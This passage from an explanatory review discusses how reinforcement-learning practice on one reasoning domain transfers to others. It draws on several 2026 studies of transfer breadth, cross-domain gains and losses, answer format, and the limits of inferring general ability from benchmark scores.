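where r̄ is the average reward of the attempts and σ is their standard deviation. Suppose the model tries a problem eight times and gets it right twice, with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The average is 0.25 and σ is about 0.43, so each right attempt scores +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Training then raises the probability of the text in the right attempts and lowers that of the others. If all eight attempts fail, every reward equals the average and the model learns nothing from the problem.

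The program checks only the final answer, so training strengthens whatever led to an accepted answer. That could be a generally useful habit, such as checking a result, or a trick that works only on these problems. The checking program can also be wrong. *Reasoning Core* (Sileo, Lacombe and Kachler, 2026) reports serious defects in 13 of the 105 tasks in Reasoning Gym, a public collection of such problems. One task gave full marks to any answer that wasn't blank.

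### Measuring gains outside the practised task

Meng, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Gym-V*, a collection of 179 visual tasks and games released in March, proposed a measure called transfer breadth. For a model trained on domain s, it adds up the improvements on every test domain t:

$$B(s) = \sum_t \max(0, \Delta_{s \to t})$$

Here Δ is the change in a model's score after training, and max(0, Δ) counts losses as zero. Suppose training on mazes changes a model's scores by +10 on mazes, +4 on charts, +1 on logic and −3 on sums. Its breadth is 10 + 4 + 1 + 0 = 15. If training on charts adds 2 points on charts and 3 on each of the others, its breadth is 2 + 3 + 3 + 3 = 11. Maze training has the higher breadth, even though it made the model worse at sums and its gains outside its own domain total only 5 points, compared with 9 for chart training.

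Meng and colleagues trained a model on one of six domains at a time, holding out two tasks from each domain for testing. The table gives their breadth figures for four domains and the same calculation for logic and graphs. It also separates the gain on the practised domain from the rest.

| Training domain | Breadth | Gain on own domain | Gains on other domains | Losses on other domains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
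| Cognition (rotating shapes, completing patterns) | 33.1 | 16.7 | 16.4 | 0 |
| Algorithmic (tracing procedures on grids) | 28.7 | 0.9 | 27.8 | 0 |
| Puzzles | 28.6 | 6.9 | 21.7 | 0.3 |
| Logic | 27.2 | 9.0 | 18.2 | 0.1 |
| Graphs | 23.6 | 0.1 | 23.5 | 0 |
| Geometry | 17.1 | 6.6 | 10.5 | 4.8 |

When the practised domain is excluded, Cognition drops from first place to fifth. This is slightly unfair to Cognition because it leaves out the Cognition tests, where most of the other models gained most. Geometry comes last either way and is the only domain with sizeable losses. Training on geometry lowered the puzzle score from 7.5 to 4.1 and the algorithmic score from 3.6 to 2.5, an effect researchers call negative transfer. With scores this low, a handful of answers could account for part of the fall.

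Training on games that take many moves had larger effects, both positive and negative. Training on FrozenLake, a game about crossing a grid safely, raised the score on that game from 0.3 to 97.7 but lowered the score on 2048, a number game, from 0.2 to −2.5. Training on any of the other three games raised the FrozenLake score by 26 to 45 points.

### Mathematics as practice for other things

Gym-V's tests come from the same collection as its training tasks. *TRON* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, June 2026) used tests made by other researchers. The team wrote 520 programs that generate picture problems and check the answers, sorted the programs into five groups, and trained a separate copy of Qwen3-VL-4B, a small vision-language model, on each group's problems.

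The copy trained only on mathematics improved by 20 points on a maze test, while the copy trained on spatial problems, which include finding paths, improved by only 16.7. The maze scores change in steps of a thirtieth, which suggests the test had about 30 mazes. If so, the mathematics copy solved six more mazes than before, and only one more than the spatial copy.

The researchers also chose such subtasks to illustrate gains, and the average gains over all the tests are much smaller. The original model averaged 52.6%, the copy trained on mathematics 54.4%, and a model trained on all five groups 55.2%. Mathematics practice lowered the score on MathVerse, a test of mathematical problems with figures, from 43.2% to 41.2%. All five specialists did worse than the original on PuzzleVQA, a set of visual pattern puzzles, while the model trained on all five groups did better.

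A different group, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), found that mathematics was among the least transferable domains overall. In *Transferability for General Reasoning*, they trained small text-only models on one of six domains at a time, with equal amounts of data. Practice on tables raised accuracy in a domain called simulation by 14.6 points, while practice on mathematics raised it by only 5.0. Models trained on a mixture of all six domains did better on every test than models trained on any single domain.

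They also describe what transfer means inside the network. Let g_m be the gradient for domain m, a list with one number per weight for how fast the model's error on m grows as that weight grows. A small training step of size η on domain m changes the error L on another domain j by

$$L_j(\theta - \eta g_m) \approx L_j(\theta) - \eta\, g_m^{\mathsf T} g_j$$

where θ stands for the weights. Take a model with two weights. If g_m is (2, 1) and g_j is (1, 1), the product is 3, so practice on m also reduces the error on j. If g_j is (−1, 1), the product is −1 and the practice does harm. The group used this to choose which domain to train on next, preferring those whose gradients pointed the same way as the others'. Average accuracy rose by up to 2.8 points over a method that considered only where the model was currently learning, and performance fell sharply when they removed this part of the method.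 So the alignment of gradients does help to predict transfer. It doesn't explain why two subjects pull the weights the same way.

The two studies may disagree about mathematics because they differ in their models, their tests, or whether their problems involve pictures. The ranking of tasks may also vary from model to model. Sileo and colleagues ranked tasks by how much practice on each helped a model on other tasks. The rankings for two sizes of one model put 84% to 94% of task pairs in the same order. The ranking for a model from another family matched theirs on 34% to 72% of pairs, and agreement was below chance on one collection of tasks.

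*Where and What to Reward?* (Yin, Fu and colleagues, 2026) is the best-controlled comparison of subjects. It kept the training method and the number of questions (5,000) fixed and varied only the questions and the reward. The starting model, Qwen3-4B-Base, had learned mainly to predict text. Some copies were trained on competition mathematics, with a program checking the answers. Others were trained on everyday chat requests, scored by a reward model, a network trained to predict which answers people prefer.

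| Test | Before training | Mathematics practice | Chat practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics problems (MATH500) | 71.6% | 79.8% | 79.2% |
| Hard competition mathematics (AIME) | 7.7% | 14.3% | 11.7% |
| Short programming problems (HumanEval) | 58.5% | 82.9% | 82.3% |
| Open-ended requests (AlpacaEval 2) | 4.3% | 29.9% | 61.2% |

Mathematics practice raised the programming score by 24 points, although the questions contained almost no programming. Chat practice raised it just as much, and raised the mathematics score nearly as much as mathematics practice did. For a model at this early stage, most of the gain on problems with right answers evidently doesn't depend on the practised subject. The subject and the reward mattered much more for open-ended requests, so mathematics practice did not provide most of the gains that chat practice did.

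### Shared steps of work

The most common explanation for transfer is that different subjects require the same steps. In TRON, Yang and colleagues distinguish how a problem looks from the ability it requires. Long geometric deductions and mazes look different, but both need many steps in the right order. They explain the drop in MathVerse scores the same way. Several versions of its problems leave out the written description, so the model mainly has to read figures, which mathematics practice never taught as a separate skill. The explanation is plausible, but they arrived at it after seeing the scores, and they ran no experiment that added or removed a shared step while keeping the rest the same.

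Ritchie, Mehta and colleagues at Surge AI, a company that produces training data, applied a similar explanation to much longer tasks in *Post-Training on Office Work Improves Software Engineering* (August 2026). They trained Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, a far larger model, on 363 office tasks involving documents, spreadsheets, calendars and web research. None of the tasks involved software engineering, but the model's success rate on SWE-Bench Pro, which tests whether models can fix problems in real software projects, rose from 20.5% to 26.3%.

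That is about 42 more of the 731 tasks. The trained model solved 77 that the original had failed, which implies that it also failed about 35 that the original had solved. It ran a formal test in 73.3% of its attempts, up from 37.5%, and added an average of 112 lines of code, down from 416. Ritchie and colleagues think that office work taught the model to choose sensible intermediate goals, keep track of its findings and the overall requirements, and check the result.

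The researchers rightly call the cause a hypothesis. They trained one model once, never varied the task features they think matter, and had no comparison model trained with the same effort on software. The training also began with 3,000 recorded solutions by another model, Kimi K2.6, so some of the new habits may have come from imitation.

Sileo and colleagues ran a controlled test that counts against the simplest version of the idea, that the steps themselves transfer. They mixed generated problems into the ordinary training data of small models, mostly showing the models correct answers instead of rewarding their attempts. For tasks such as finding the shortest path through a network of points, one version of the data contained only the answer, and another contained every step of a correct search procedure. The version with steps helped less on other tasks, whether or not the two versions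 had equal amounts of training text, and it still helped less when the written steps were shortened. The pixel networks of Chu and colleagues did gain from practising every step, but on the same kind of problem they had practised.

### Answer format and length

Practice might also raise scores by teaching the model to format its answers correctly. Yin and colleagues checked this on their 500 mathematics problems by counting reasoning errors separately from correct answers in the wrong format. Mathematics practice reduced formatting errors from 1.8% to 0.6% and reasoning errors from 26.6% to 19.6%, so formatting accounts for 1.2 of the 8.2 points gained. The advantage of chat practice on open-ended requests also remained after correcting for length and layout on a second test, Arena-Hard, where chat practice won 77.0% of comparisons and mathematics practice won 62.8%.

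In experiments by Sileo and colleagues, practice problems with long descriptions tended to make models worse at predicting ordinary web text. Puzzles on grids seemed especially harmful, but the difference disappeared once the researchers accounted for the length of the problems and answers. On a set of reasoning questions, most of the harm remained after the same correction, so length can't be the whole explanation there.

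The form of the answer can also affect how much of a model's ability shows up. In October, Nishat, Lehmann and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned three small models on coloured-grid puzzles in *A Systematic Study of Small Language Models on Abstract Reasoning Tasks*. They compared asking for the finished grid with asking for a short program that would produce it. Qwen1.5-MoE, a model that uses only part of its weights for each word, solved 33.7% of the puzzles when it wrote out the grid and 59.0% when it wrote a program.

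### Shortcuts that suit one domain

A model can also learn something that works only where it practised. Meng and colleagues suggest this about geometry, because many of their geometry tasks ask for one number that a model can estimate from the picture, whereas algorithmic tasks require it to work through a procedure. They also suggest that the careful, local moves that succeed in FrozenLake would be bad strategy in 2048, which depends on the whole board. They did not test either suggestion. Geometry also had the fewest tasks of any domain, eight in all, so the cause may be a lack of variety rather than geometry itself.

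If practice teaches shortcuts, more practice should eventually stop helping on other tasks. Sileo and colleagues looked for this pattern by training models briefly on each of 95 Reasoning Gym tasks. Half-learned tasks transferred better than mastered ones by about half a standard deviation, but the uncertainty runs from just below zero to almost one standard deviation. The smaller of the two models mastered only six tasks. Mastery was also not assigned at random, so the mastered tasks may be easy ones from which a model learns little.

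Nishat and colleagues have the clearest evidence of narrow learning. Their puzzles came from programs that each apply one rule to endless new grids, so they could test a model on fresh examples of rules it had practised. Practising 193 rules instead of 60 raised Qwen3-1.7B's accuracy on a common set of 50 practised rules from 39.3% to 51.6%. In its best set-up, the model solved 54.4% of new puzzles with familiar rules, but on the evaluation puzzles of the original ARC benchmark it never scored above 3.5% during training. The other two models reached 2.75% and 2.0%.

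The original puzzles are harder as well as unfamiliar, so both factors contribute to this drop. A second experiment avoids this problem by keeping the rules the same and changing only the grid size. Small grids were at most 15 by 15 squares.

| Model | Trained on small, tested on small | Trained on small, tested on large | Trained on large, tested on large | Trained on large, tested on small |
|---|---|---|---|---|
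| Qwen3-1.7B | 68.5% | 24.3% | 65.0% | 51.4% |
| Qwen1.5-MoE | 53.1% | 12.7% | 42.4% | 36.4% |
| T5Gemma | 64.4% | 5.9% | 33.9% | 45.0% |

A model that had learned only the rule "join the coloured bars into a stack" would apply it to grids of any size. These models lost most of their accuracy on larger grids. Part of what they learned may have been specific to the grid size, or they may have understood the rule but lost their place while writing out the answer, since larger grids make longer text. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations. It also covers only small models, whereas the much larger GPT-6 Astra works out the rules of unfamiliar ARC games in a few moves.

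### From many good scores to general ability

*When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose* (Reynolds, July 2026) explains why higher scores in law, mathematics, programming and mazes after practice would not be enough to show that a model had become better at reasoning in general.

The argument starts from a puzzle by the philosopher Nelson Goodman. Every emerald examined so far is green, which supports the claim that all emeralds are green. The same observations fit the odd claim that all emeralds are "grue", meaning green if examined before a certain future date and blue otherwise. The two claims disagree only about emeralds not examined before that date, so finding more green ones before then can't decide between them.

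In Reynolds's version, good scores in many subjects fit the claim that a model has general ability, but they also fit narrower claims, for example that it does well when problems are short, come in a familiar form, resemble its training data or need no outside tools. Adding a fifth subject with equally short and familiar problems doesn't rule out any of these claims. An evaluator has to change the suspected condition, as Nishat and colleagues did with grid size. This might show that half of the apparent ability depends on a condition nobody had thought to vary.

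We can't simply combine results from separate studies either. Chat practice made the model of Yin and colleagues better at mathematics, and mathematics practice made the TRON model better at mazes, but this doesn't show that chat practice improves performance on mazes. The models were different, and mathematics practice may have taught the TRON model something other than what chat practice taught the other one.

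An average can also hide changes in individual results. In Reynolds's example, half of 100 test items improve by 0.2 and half get worse by the same amount, so the average doesn't move. The office-work result is a milder case, where the net gain was 42 software tasks but the outcome changed on about 112.

Scores in different subjects rise and fall together, which is a stronger argument for general ability than the number of subjects. Reynolds cites a study of 591 language models and 12 tests that found a strong common factor. But such patterns can change as models do. Reynolds also cites a preliminary analysis of four benchmarks, in which one factor accounted for 92% of the variation among models from 2023 and 2024, but only 64% once models that reason at length before answering had arrived. Reynolds doesn't deny that evidence for broad ability can accumulate, but each extension needs its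 own test, and the conclusion covers only what has been tested.

### Why a recogniser would not gain in the same way

Every model in these experiments could already read questions and write answers, so none of the experiments shows a narrow system becoming broad. Ritchie and colleagues suggest that practice on office tasks made their model better at using knowledge it had acquired from text prediction. The practice tasks contained no code, and the model could solve a fifth of the software problems before the practice began.

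Reinforcement learning can only strengthen attempts that a model sometimes makes. A digit classifier has no way to write a route through a maze, so all its attempts would fail and its weights would not change. Engineers could give it a new output layer and train it on labelled mazes, as Cireşan and colleagues did with letters, but this would only add one more task that somebody had prepared for it. A system can also lose breadth, and Chettaoui and colleagues measured such a loss in a version of CLIP fine-tuned to recognise faces.

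The Gym-V scores show that the starting point can matter a lot, even among broad abilities. Before training, the model scored 36.7 on logic and 31.6 on cognition, and every kind of practice raised both, by 5 to 17 points. On graph problems it scored 1.2, and no kind of practice raised that above 2.6. Practice on other graph problems raised it only to 1.3. FrozenLake was an exception. The model began at 0.3 and gained at least 25 points from practice on any other game.
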